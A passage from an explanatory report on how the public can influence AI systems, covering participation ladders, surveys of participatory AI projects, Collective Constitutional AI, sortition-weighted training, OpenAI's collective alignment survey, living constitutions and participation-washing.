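| 2 | The panel writes usable rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria set beforehand |
| 3 | The panel's rules bind the company, provided that they are feasible and within the panel's remit |
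| 4 | The company also commits to starting a binding process whenever a set condition is met, such as plans to deploy a new model |
| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes |

A company can give participants different levels of influence over different decisions. It might let a panel write rules for the model's behaviour (level 4) but keep a veto over releases (level 2). It could also make a panel's decision binding for only two years.

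The level measures how much power the company has given up, but not how well people use it. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess the quality of the process, including whether participants are representative and well informed and whether outsiders can follow what happened. They also assess whether the company can bind itself to the result, and whether the public knows about the process and accepts it.

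So far, companies have given up little power. In *Participatory AI*, Davies, Colom and colleagues (2025) place a few early company-led experiments at the bottom of the scale, where the public's views only inform the company. They knew of no large-scale example of level 5.

### Grading one panel on all three scales

Suppose a company asks 100 people to rank rules for its chatbot, adopts the ones it likes and publishes no reasons.

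| Scale | Grade | What the grade shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnstein's ladder | Consultation, or placation at most | The company kept the right to decide | How the company chose the panel, and whether members discussed the rules |
| Fung's dimensions | Unknown selection, ranking, advice only | The panel's authority, separately from who was on it and how they communicated | Whether the company must consult again |
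| Democracy Levels | Level 1 | The company chose the subject and could ignore the answer | The quality of the process, which needs a separate assessment |

On Arnstein's ladder, the panel counts as consultation if the company treats the ranking as a survey. It might count as placation if the company appoints the members as advisers. Arnstein classes both as tokenism.

An evaluator using Fung's dimensions would have to ask how the company recruited the 100 people. A random sample might represent its users fairly well but could still miss small groups. A group that makes up 1% of users would have about a 37% chance of being left off the panel entirely. If the chatbot treats that group particularly badly, the company would need to reserve seats for its members.

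The Democracy Levels are most helpful for deciding what to change. The panel is at level 1 because the company can reject any rule for any reason. To reach level 2, the company could ask the panel for rules it can use directly, announce its grounds for a veto in advance, and adopt every rule that it doesn't amend or veto on those grounds. Publishing its reasons afterwards would not raise the panel's level, but it would help outsiders follow and challenge the decision.

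None of the three grades shows how much the panel changed the rules. A company that adopted only rules it had already planned would get the same grades as one that rewrote half its draft. An evaluator should therefore publish the grades with a comparison of the rules before and after the panel met.

### What participants could change in 80 projects

In the fullest early survey of participation in AI design, Delgado and colleagues (2023) used a scale with four modes. A project may consult people about their preferences, include them in discussions of existing options, collaborate with them on new designs, or let them own the process, deciding both how it works and what it produces.

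They applied this scale to 80 research papers that described using participatory methods to design an AI system. Two researchers coded the papers and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects. Most projects only consulted people, usually about details.

| What participants did or could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Help to shape the user interface | 80 |
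| Help to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Give input on the model, such as its type, features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Rule out the use of AI | 0 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Take part throughout the design process | 3 |
| Discuss early on how the participation itself should work | 0 |

If a city were designing software to rank applications for housing aid, a typical participatory project would ask residents how the screen should explain a ranking, but not what should make one application more urgent than another. The decision about urgency would affect them far more.

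The interviews suggest that developers often wanted to share more power than their employers allowed. Managers set targets and deadlines, and academics had to publish quickly or find new funding. Participants could often discuss how an organisation would use AI but not whether it should. One interviewee had become "a little jaded" about whether companies would change course because of what participants wanted.

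The survey probably missed some of the deepest participation. Delgado and colleagues searched computing conferences, so they may have missed journal articles and reports from policy organisations. Their choice of papers also partly explains why they found no cases of participants ruling out AI. If residents had persuaded a city to abandon its software, researchers would have had no system to describe.

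### What the atlas adds

Mushkani's 2026 atlas of 131 projects seems to show much deeper participation than the 2023 survey. It classes 39 projects as community-led, 26 as co-design and 22 as participatory governance, but only six as public consultation. People helped formulate the problem in 65% of the atlas's projects, while they helped shape the system's scope and purpose in only 10% of those in the survey.

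This doesn't show that participation improved in three years, because the two studies selected projects differently. The atlas leaves out projects with no documented means of influence and concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian work. Mushkani drew many of the projects from a review of 95 projects by Magana Arango and Shilton, in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*. They looked for variety and stopped when further projects no longer added a new region, theory, method or form of participation. A collection made this way can provide examples but can't show what is typical.

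Mushkani looked for further projects by searching for keywords, following links from known organisations and checking places such as cities' public registers of algorithms. For each project, the atlas records who took part, by what method and at which stages. It also grades the evidence, with 98 of the 131 records given an A, eight a B and 25 a C. Mushkani marked 24 records for further review, often because it was hard to tell whether people were influencing an AI system or only discussing AI policy.

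It is easier to record the stage at which people participated than to establish how much influence they had. A project counts under problem formulation if people had a documented way to affect its aim, whether or not the aim changed. Mushkani looks for signs that input changed decisions, but much of the evidence comes from the projects' own accounts. Good documentation can also reflect a project's resources for publicity. Mushkani warns that projects with funders to satisfy or staff to publicise them are easier to find than equally important local ones.

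### Where the projects are, and what is missing

More than half of the projects in the atlas are in four countries: 35 in the United States, 16 in the United Kingdom, 13 in Canada and seven in Kenya. North America and Europe together have 65, compared with 16 in Africa, 11 in Asia and seven in Latin America. The rest are in Oceania or span several regions.

Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, so the map reflects both where projects exist and how easy they are to find in those languages. A Finnish city that publishes its register of algorithms in English is more likely to appear than a farmers' group that describes its project only in Tamil. Searching in Spanish as well as English did not balance Magana Arango and Shilton's sample, in which only six projects were based in Latin America and 52% came from North America and Europe. Searching a few countries again in their main languages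 and counting the new projects would help estimate how much the atlas misses.

There is also little evidence of what happened later. The atlas gives an end year for only 29 projects and names partner organisations for 95. It marks 79 projects as active, but some may have stopped without announcing it. Evidence can also disappear. When Magana Arango and Shilton repeated their searches in 2024, Colombia's AI policy website had gone offline after a change of government. An evaluator may therefore know that people had influence at the start of a project but be unable to find out whether they kept it.

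### Who gets invited

Recruitment can limit participants' influence before anyone meets. In the 2023 survey, project leaders identified and chose most of the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at how this happens, drawing on 37 AI projects and interviews with five researchers who had recruited participants or partners.

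Researchers started recruitment in 24 projects and participants started it in five. Projects most often involved people who would use the system (24 projects) and people who supplied or labelled data (23). Only 14 involved people about whom the system would make decisions.

If a hospital were developing software to write medical notes, this pattern would bring in nurses more often than patients. Nurses might ask for shorter notes, while patients might care more about having their symptoms recorded accurately. Giving the nurses a binding vote would not correct the imbalance, because nobody would be there to raise the patients' concerns.

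Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, found a similar pattern when they interviewed 18 people who run participatory projects. These organisers usually prioritised the system's intended users and had more trouble involving people it affected indirectly. One said of medical algorithms, "We're nowhere near having patients participate in algorithm development." Some also questioned whether people who merely consume a product need to take part.

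Most projects in Kim and colleagues' sample found people through organisations such as charities, universities or advocacy groups. Seventeen used advertisements, websites, social media or similar channels, and ten used personal networks. But all five interviewees said they relied heavily on personal networks, which suggests that published papers often leave this out. The interviewees may not be typical, because Kim and colleagues already knew them. The published record is certainly incomplete, because 20 of the 37 projects did not explain how they recruited every group involved.

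Researchers have practical reasons for starting with people they know. Emails to strangers often fail, and one interviewee described a colleague who had written to dozens of local charities without starting any collaborations. Some communities distrust universities because of how researchers treated them in the past. Another interviewee left out a relevant group because getting permission to include it might have added years to the study, and regretted it.

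Working through an existing organisation solves some of these problems, but it lets the organisation's leaders decide who hears about the project. Even so, an organised group may have more influence than a more representative set of strangers. Some of the organisers Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed worked with established groups to balance power. Arnstein thought that people on advisory boards depended on good technical help and on a community organised to press their demands. After a randomly chosen panel disbands, nobody is left to press its demands. A project could combine the two approaches by reserving some seats for representatives chosen by community groups and filling the rest at random.

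### When more influence could make things worse

Arnstein's ladder encourages people to think that a higher rung is always better. The American Planning Association's summary of *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* notes that she listed several criticisms of citizen control but still argued for pursuing it. Delgado and colleagues don't assume that every project should hand ownership to participants. Skeptics of greater influence argue that participants may lack time, expertise or the authority to speak for others.

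The time participation takes is a real problem, but participants wouldn't need to make every decision. They could set a policy and leave developers to apply it. One developer told Delgado and colleagues that full participation would mean having people come to the office and make every decision, leaving them no life of their own. Delgado and colleagues call this a straw man that seems to serve partly as an excuse for involving people less. Under Ovadya and colleagues' scale, a company can also share power over a few important decisions and keep power over the rest. Davies and colleagues accept that participation can't happen everywhere all the time, and recommend choosing the points where it matters most. Paying participants would also help those who can't afford to take part for free.

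Some developers save time by training a model to vote as participants would. In one project that allocated resources, participants changed their minds during the training exercise. They might begin by thinking only about their own access, then wonder whether they should consider poverty and income too. The developer compared capturing their values to "trying to hit a moving target". Such a model reflects only what participants thought at the time, so it can't replace asking them again.

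Several developers defended brief consultation as better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues reply that it can be worse than nothing, because it may take up people's time purely for the developer's benefit or give an organisation an excuse not to run a more serious process.

The objection about expertise is strongest when nobody has explained the choices. One developer said that community members could not discuss design options until someone had explained their effects. Arnstein gives an older example, in which poor mothers said in survey after survey that they most wanted playgrounds. Most didn't know what else they could ask for, and they might have put free health insurance first if they had known it was possible. If the surveys had been binding, officials would have had to act on a choice that the mothers might not have made with better information.

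Participants' limited knowledge is a good reason to inform them before asking them to decide, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to experts. The Denver planners were experts, and they misunderstood why residents used expensive shops. Participants also don't need to understand everything about a model to judge its effects. Patients can decide whether note-taking software should ask about an unclear statement or guess at its meaning without knowing how the software works. Engineers can then report whether the patients' choice is feasible. Ovadya and colleagues allow this exception even for binding decisions. But a feasible decision can still be unwise, and they warn that giving more power to a badly informed or unrepresentative process can bind everyone to a poor decision.

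Participants' lack of a mandate is harder to deal with. Nobody elected the 100 people on the chatbot panel, and the company's other users never agreed to let them decide. The problem is worse when developers rely on stand-ins. One interviewee in the 2023 survey recruited employees of a technology company to represent people of similar backgrounds, but admitted that these employees might be unusual. Arnstein warned about officials filling a few seats with handpicked "worthy" poor people who answered to no one in their community.

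Defenders of the panel can fairly argue that it should have some influence because the company's managers have no mandate from users either, but this doesn't establish that the panel should have the final say. The company will still exist, and may still be legally responsible for the chatbot, after the panel disbands. A more convincing approach is to let people choose their own representatives, require them to report back, and limit their power to matters that concern the people who chose them. For example, a speakers' association could set terms for recordings of its own members, but it would need wider agreement before deciding how an AI system should use the whole language.

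## Whether public input changes the system and improves it

Public input improves an AI system only if the developer turns what people say they want into written rules and trains a model on them, the model then behaves differently, and the difference helps somebody. Even when a panel rewrites a company's rules, the company's chatbot may not behave differently, or may behave differently without making anyone better off.

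Suppose patients want a hospital's note-taking software to ask about unclear statements instead of guessing. The developer might write the rule too vaguely, or train the model in a way that barely reflects it. Even if the software asks, busy doctors might dismiss its questions, leaving the notes no more accurate. If the patients' preference had an 80% chance of getting through each of the four steps, from writing the rule to producing more accurate notes, it would have only about a 41% chance of improving their records.

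| Link | Evidence an evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Input to written rule | The rules before and after, everything participants proposed, and the method of choosing among proposals |
| Written rule to training | A record of how the developer used each rule in training |
| Training to behaviour | Tests of each rule on two models that differ only in whether their training included it |
| Behaviour to effect on people | A comparison of what happens to people who use, or are affected by, each model |

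### Collective Constitutional AI

The founding experiment covers the first three links. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write that they believe the resulting language model was the first trained on rules collected from the public.

They used Constitutional AI, a method in which a developer trains a model on a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model first revises its own answers to fit the principles. An AI system then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better follows a principle, and the developer trains the model on those choices.

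The researchers recruited a sample of 1,002 adults that matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography. They couldn't balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools didn't allow it. They also accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted too many spam answers. The filter left out people who knew little about AI, although a chatbot may affect them too.

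Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. After voting, they could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant entries, which left 275. They judged "The AI should report illegal activity" irrelevant because the model could not report anything.

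To choose among the 275, the researchers sorted participants by voting pattern into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. They then gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus", which is the share of group A that agrees multiplied by the share of group B that agrees:

GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 83% of all participants support it, but it scores 0.57, below the cut-off of 0.723, so it fails. The formula protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also lets either group block a rule that most people want.

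The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and kept the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution had 75 rules.

About half of the ideas in the public rules also appeared in Anthropic's version. The public rules put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. More than half of them described behaviour that people wanted, while Anthropic's rules focused on behaviour to avoid.

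### How the two models differed

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, which they called the standard constitution. Everything else was the same, including the other training data, the number of training steps and the random seeds.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
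| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The models were equally capable. An Elo score reflects how often human raters preferred one model's answers to another's. A gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer the standard model about 53% of the time. The paper's abstract calls the two models equivalent on this measure, although the difference was just large enough to be statistically significant. The paper labels the score "harmlessness" in the text but "harmfulness" in the table. The text's label fits the method better, since raters chose the answers they preferred. If that label is correct, the public's rules made the model very slightly less safe.

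The clearest gain was in social bias. The BBQ test measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question about people doesn't include enough information to answer it. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, especially disability.

Huang and colleagues also compared the models' answers to opinion polls with those of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. The public's rules made the model's answers two to three percentage points less like those of every political group, without moving the model towards either side. The drop probably occurred because the model more often declined to give an opinion. This isn't necessarily a failure, since people with strong political views may still want a chatbot that keeps out of politics.

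When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. Two of the researchers had written such prompts to bring out differences between the constitutions, so these examples can't show how often ordinary users would notice a difference.

The experiment is weakest in showing that the rules shaped the models' behaviour, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (February 2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, stated that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle. It cites earlier work by Kundu and colleagues, who found that a few broad principles made a model fairly harmless, but specific ones were better at steering details of its behaviour.

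Many of the public's rules were broad, such as the rule to be "fair and impartial". In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares a trained model to a judge and points out that the full meaning of a legal rule emerges as judges apply it to varied cases. The words "fair and impartial" likewise don't settle how a model should answer in every case. To test whether a model applies the rule as participants intended, researchers could write several difficult situations, show participants both models' answers and ask which was closer to what they had meant by fair.

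### Authorship and wording

The models differed only in their constitutions, so the text of the constitutions best explains the differences in behaviour. This doesn't show that public authorship reduces bias, because the training would have produced the same model if Anthropic's staff had written the same 75 rules.

The public can therefore affect behaviour only by supplying rules that the staff would not have written. The most plausible example is disability, where participants asked for a specific focus on accessibility that Anthropic's constitution lacked, and disability bias fell sharply. But the constitutions also differed in style. The researchers removed repeated ideas from the public version, whereas Anthropic's used the word "harmless" six times. They also kept the public's more positive phrasing. Either difference might have affected the bias scores.

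Training a third model could separate the effects of content and style. Researchers would rewrite Anthropic's constitution in the public version's style, without adding any ideas, and train the model on it. If bias fell just as much, the style would explain the improvement.

Testing whether public authorship itself reduces bias would take several constitutions written by the public and several written by staff. Five public panels and five teams of staff could each write one in the same format, and researchers could train a small model on each. If the panels' models were consistently less biased, public authorship would probably be the cause. With only one constitution of each kind, the result might depend on which thousand Americans took part, or on who was at Anthropic when the company wrote its own.

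### How weighting can reverse a result

The influence of a group of participants depends on how many of its members take part and how much each person's answer counts. Suppose one group makes up half the population but only a fifth of a sample. If 80% of that group and 30% of everyone else favour a rule, unweighted support is

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%

and the rule fails under majority voting. Weighting each group by its true share of the population gives

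0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%

and the rule passes, although nobody has changed their mind.

Each member of the underrepresented group now counts four times as much as anybody else, which makes the result less certain. In a sample of 100, 20 people would represent half the population, and the 55% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. With 1,000 people, the margin would shrink to about three. Neither a larger sample nor weighting would help if the group's members who took part were unlike those who stayed away.

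The result also depends on how votes are counted. If these were the two opinion groups on Polis, the rule would score 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for group-aware consensus and fail by a wide margin, whatever the size of the groups. A developer could therefore use the same answers to report that the public accepted the rule or that it rejected it. Publishing the method before collecting votes would prevent the developer from choosing the more convenient result.

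### Training on a representative panel

Many developers train models on people's choices between answers, without written rules. These people are often whoever was easiest to recruit. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) tested whether a more representative group would produce a model closer to the public's values. Sortition is selection by lottery, as in a citizens' assembly.

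They used PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored several models' replies and gave details about themselves. From 1,394 raters, a computer drew a panel of 145 that approximately matched US adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. The researchers trained one model, called Hard Panel, only on these people's choices. For another, called Soft Panel, they kept everybody's choices but weighted each person by the chance that the lottery would select them. The training minimised

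(1/145) × Σ πᵢLᵢ

where πᵢ is person i's chance of selection and Lᵢ measures how badly the model fits that person's choices. Hard Panel training minimised the average Lᵢ of the 145 people on the one panel drawn. Sana and colleagues prove that the Soft Panel formula equals the average of that figure over all the panels that the lottery might have drawn, with likelier panels counting for more.

For comparison, they trained models on everyone's unweighted choices and on a sample of American raters that PRISM's creators had marked as representative. They also included the original model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without this training.

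| Rank | Training data | Raters | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 |
| 2 | PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 |
| 3 | Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| 4 | Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| 5 | None | 0 | 0 |

Sana and colleagues ranked the models against the public constitution from Huang and colleagues' experiment. They tested each model on 40 questions for each of its 75 rules and compared the answers. The Hard Panel model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time, while the Soft Panel model did so only 52.0% of the time. Smaller models ranked in the same order, with smaller gaps.

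Representation alone does not easily explain the difference between the two panels. Soft Panel training barely improved on unweighted training, even though it fits the choices of all the possible panels on average and so might be expected to capture much of the benefit of a representative one. Training on one particular panel did much better. The lottery might have drawn an unusually good panel. Repetition may also have helped, because the researchers gave every model the same number of training steps, which meant going through the panel's small dataset about 20 times and the full dataset only twice. When they shortened the training for the two small datasets, the models ranked in the same order and the gaps narrowed slightly, but the Hard Panel model was still trained on each choice about 12 times.

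A model trained on 145 randomly chosen raters would help separate these explanations, but the five models did not include one. Drawing several panels by lottery would show how much the result depends on who is selected.

The panel was also less American than its American quotas for age, education and religion suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. Someone in Britain can fill these quotas without sharing American views on how a chatbot should behave.

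### AI judges

Sana and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, rather than any Americans, to judge which answers best followed the public's rules. GPT-5.2 also wrote all 3,000 test questions. It ranked the answers to each question five times, with the answers in a different order each time.

GPT-5.2's five rankings for each question largely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.78 on a scale where 1 means identical. The model was therefore fairly consistent, but it could have made the same error about fairness all five times. The researchers also combined the rankings by six methods, such as awarding points for each position or counting wins minus losses between pairs of models. All six gave the same order, so the choice of method does not explain the result, but they all used GPT-5.2's rankings.

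GPT-5.2, the judge, also chose the longer of two answers 53.7% of the time. Sana and colleagues conclude that this preference is too small to explain their main ranking, which is reasonable for the Hard Panel model's 61.8%. But the Soft Panel model's 52.0% is closer to 50% than the judge's preference for length is, so a slight difference in answer length might explain it.

AI judges make large experiments affordable, and people could check a sample of their work. If 200 Americans each judged a different 15 of the 3,000 questions, every question would get one human opinion. Researchers could then see whether people preferred the Hard Panel model about as often as GPT-5.2 did, and on which rules the two disagreed. Huang and colleagues used human raters to compare helpfulness and harmlessness, but the raters were paid workers, not the people who had written the rules.

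### Rules drawn from reasons

Developers can also ask an AI system to infer written rules from people's choices. This avoids asking the public to write rules, but the same choice can have many explanations. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who typed, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two models replied that they didn't understand. A rater preferred the longer reply, so an AI system might infer that people want more detail. But the rater wrote that the shorter reply sounded snarky and dismissive.

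Bell and colleagues used an existing method to produce ten rules from people's choices alone. They then produced ten more from people's written reasons, together with general statements about how AI should behave. Of the 101 people they surveyed, 51 compared the two full sets and 50 rated single rules without seeing either full set.

| Question to the 51 people comparing sets | Preferred the set from reasons and values | Preferred the set from choices | Tie |
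|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you prefer personally? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which should govern AI for the US population? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which has the better moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Which could a diverse community accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 |

Even with so few people, the preference is too strong to be due to chance. With 41 of 51 in favour, support in a larger group of similar people would probably lie between about 68% and 89%. However, the people who rated single rules showed almost no preference. The only clear difference was in fairness, where the rules drawn from choices averaged 4.33 out of 5, compared with 4.08.

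Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts, but their materials suggest a simpler explanation for much of the result. The set drawn from choices consisted almost entirely of advice on style, such as using paragraphs and giving detailed answers. The other set also included rules about acting impartially and avoiding false or harmful information. People looking at one rule at a time would not notice that a set lacked ethical rules.

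The survey also can't show how much the written reasons helped, because the preferred set drew on the general value statements too. Raters judging ordinary conversations seldom mentioned safety or fairness in their reasons, but both came up much more often in the value statements. A third set based only on choices and reasons would have separated the two effects.

The researchers then trained a model on each set. The two models scored nearly the same on knowledge and social bias, so a constitution that people prefer doesn't seem to always reduce bias as Huang and colleagues' did. On 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the researchers labelled 11% of the reasons-and-values model's answers as harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% of the other model's. This is better evidence of a change in behaviour than the standard benchmarks provide, but it would be stronger if people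 outside the project had labelled the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

In August 2025, OpenAI applied public input to rules it was already using. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out the behavior it wants from its models. Participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they did not.

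LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that agreement was 80% and that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, then adopted some, deferred others and declined the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility.

The effect of public input on the rules should be unusually easy to check in this exercise. OpenAI published its rules before asking anyone about them, so outsiders can compare the versions, and Longterm Wiki reports that the survey data are also public. But OpenAI decided which disagreements became proposals and which proposals were feasible, so participants could not force any change.

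High agreement is also ambiguous. The Model Spec may reflect what people around the world want, or people may tend to accept reasonable-sounding rules from a well-known company. OpenAI could test this by showing some participants a version with several rules reversed. If 80% still agreed, the original figure would be very weak evidence that the Model Spec reflects what people want.

Changes to the Model Spec can affect the models, since OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls it a shared framework for training and evaluation. It is harder to establish whether the survey changed the models' behaviour. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models followed the Model Spec significantly better than its best system from May 2024. The company believed most of the improvement came from better training, though some might have come from changes to the rules. Those results came out six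 months before the survey's, so they can't measure its effect. To measure it, OpenAI would need to test models on the changed rules before and after the change, and separate the effect of the rule changes from that of everything else it altered in the new models.

### Disagreement that averages hide

In the weighting example, 55% of the population supports the rule, but 70% of one half opposes it. If a developer adopts the rule, the model applies it to everyone, and the constitution doesn't show that anyone objected. Under group-aware consensus, the developer would leave the rule out, with no record in the constitution that most people wanted it.

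Huang and colleagues found little disagreement to hide. They measured how divided participants were with the formula

PI = 1 − |share agreeing − share disagreeing|

which gives 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when opinion is evenly split. The median was 0.25, equivalent to about 88% on one side and 12% on the other if nobody passes. They suggest that public participation could therefore transcend partisan divides.

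That may be too hopeful, because people can easily agree on broad statements. Under the public constitution, the model should both be as helpful as possible and protect privacy. Most people would accept both rules, but they might disagree about whether a chatbot should help someone find a former partner's address. Participants never voted on such conflicts. The researchers left the model to resolve them, and they acknowledge that choosing between conflicting principles needs much more human input.

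A more recent proposal, *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), would record disagreement in the constitution itself. It is meant for publicly supported national models and uses Denmark as its example. Citizens would propose and challenge rules, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide on them. The committee would mark a rule as settled if people broadly agreed on it, and as underdetermined if it deliberately left the matter open, perhaps because the law differs between countries. It would mark a rule as contested if an identifiable group still objected after an informed discussion, over values rather than facts. A contested rule would appear with the minority's alternative beside it, and the committee would review the rule regularly.

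Under this system, the rule with 55% support would stay in the constitution along with the objection from the other half of the population. Anyone could compare successive versions to see whether the same group kept losing. The developer would still have to decide what the model does when the two texts conflict. The model might present both views, follow the majority's text by default or refer the question to a person.

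Beltoft and colleagues tested this process in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a 50-member committee, half of it developers. Some citizens tried to get harmful rules adopted, and the process usually kept these rules out until more than 55% of citizens were acting in bad faith. Nobody has yet tried the process with real citizens or trained a model on the result.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that all the developers were honest. When at least three-quarters of citizens acted in bad faith, a committee with 75% developers kept out almost every harmful rule, while almost every rule adopted by a committee with 25% developers was harmful. If the developers had been dishonest, giving them more seats would presumably have made matters worse. The simulation is more informative about workload. Even with no bad actors, the committee ended with an average of 465 items still waiting,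 and only 77% of the harmless proposals had entered the constitution.

### What counts as better

These studies use "better" in at least four senses, and an improvement in one need not bring an improvement in another.

| Meaning | Best evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fairer | Less bias in all nine categories for Huang and colleagues' public model | One pair of models, and no such gain in Bell and colleagues' test |
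| Safer | Fewer harmful suggestions from Bell and colleagues' reasons-and-values model | The researchers labelled the answers themselves |
| More accepted | 41 of 51 people preferred one set of rules | They judged the rules, not a model trained on them |
| More legitimate | Huang and colleagues gave every participant an equal vote | Most people who might use the model had no vote |

The evidence on safety is mixed, since the public model did slightly worse than Anthropic's on harmlessness. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Bell and colleagues compared two sets of rules drawn from public input, neither of them written by a developer.

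No test of a model's answers can measure legitimacy. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome of a fair procedure. Beltoft and colleagues follow Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion. An equal vote partly meets Gabriel's standard but falls well short of Habermas's, because participants voted without discussion and people outside the United States had no say.

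A legitimate process can also produce a worse model. If participants insisted on a rule that made a chatbot more biased, the developer would have to choose between fairness and respecting the participants' decision. Developers should say beforehand which standard takes priority. Otherwise they could wait for the results and appeal to democratic principle only if the bias scores didn't improve.

Almost no research has tested how changes in a model's behaviour that result from public input affect people. Huang and colleagues, Sana and colleagues, and Bell and colleagues examined rules or answers, but none of them followed users over time. A hospital could do so by randomly assigning some wards to note-taking software trained on patients' rules and others to the standard version. After six months, it could compare errors in the notes, the time doctors spent correcting them, and how many patients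 trusted the record. It could also ask patients whether they would still choose the same rules, since those who wanted the software to ask more questions may change their minds after answering them.

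## Whether institutions answer to participants

A hospital could train its note-taking software on patients' rules, find that the notes improve, and drop the rules a year later without telling the patients why. To be accountable to them, the hospital would need to accept a duty to record what they asked for and explain why it accepted or rejected each request. It would also need to face a consequence for ignoring them, such as a court order or the loss of a contract.

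A hospital that only has to keep records can leave every request unanswered. If it must also give reasons, patients can challenge bad reasons, but the hospital can still repeat them. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) uses the term "nominal transparency" for information that people can't understand or act on.

### Participation-washing

Participation-washing means presenting a process as participatory when it gives participants little or no influence. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned AI researchers that other fields already had this problem. In international development, agencies had used participation to overcome local resistance to their plans. Some cities require workshops before approving a building project, but the experts who run the workshops may ignore what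 residents say.

Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work is supplying data or labour that improves a model. People may not notice they are doing it, as when Google Maps uses their movements to predict traffic, or may be more aware, as when they label photographs to prove to a website that they are human. In participation as consultation, designers ask people for their views during short projects. Participation as justice requires a lasting partnership in which communities help to decide "if and how a model should be built" (*Participation in the age of foundation models*, 2024).

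Sloane and colleagues give an economic explanation for the shortage of such partnerships. Software is most profitable when a company can sell it in new places at little extra cost, but a partnership takes time and money in each place. A company might therefore consult residents in the first city and sell the product in 50 others without asking anyone there. Sloane and colleagues support this with examples but don't measure how often it happens. Some company staff recognise the danger. In *Going public* (2023), an interview study of commercial AI labs, two interviewees used the term "participation washing" themselves. Many of the interviewees who wanted to give participants real decision-making power found that other obstacles prevented it.

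People who do unpaid data work, such as labelling photographs, have no influence over the model, but this is not participation-washing by itself because nobody has claimed that they do. It would become participation-washing if the company cited their labels as proof that the public had helped to design its product. For such work, Sloane and colleagues recommend asking for consent, offering a way to opt out and paying those who take part.

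### Three American cases

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) try to explain why participation so often changes nothing, even after decades of criticism. They read 22 documents about three public systems: eight on a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seven on facial recognition in Detroit, and seven on Oakland's surveillance law. The documents include contracts, policies, evaluations and ordinances, and each case includes one document from a community group.

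They used critical discourse analysis, which treats a document's wording as evidence of who holds power. For each document, they noted whether residents spoke in their own words, what terms described residents' input and justified the decision, and where residents' views appeared. They also noted what residents had said elsewhere that the document left out. For example, a 2019 Allegheny document calls community engagement "a priority for the County throughout the project" and reports that the county held six meetings, but not what anyone said at them.

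| Case | What people asked for | What the documents recorded | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny | Affected families objected to treating poverty as a sign of risk | Meetings, questions about data, and tests of accuracy | Nothing that Pandey and Saxena could trace to the objection |
| Detroit | An end to police facial recognition | Opposition, and a vote to extend the contract | The contract continued, but a 2021 law set rules for later purchases |
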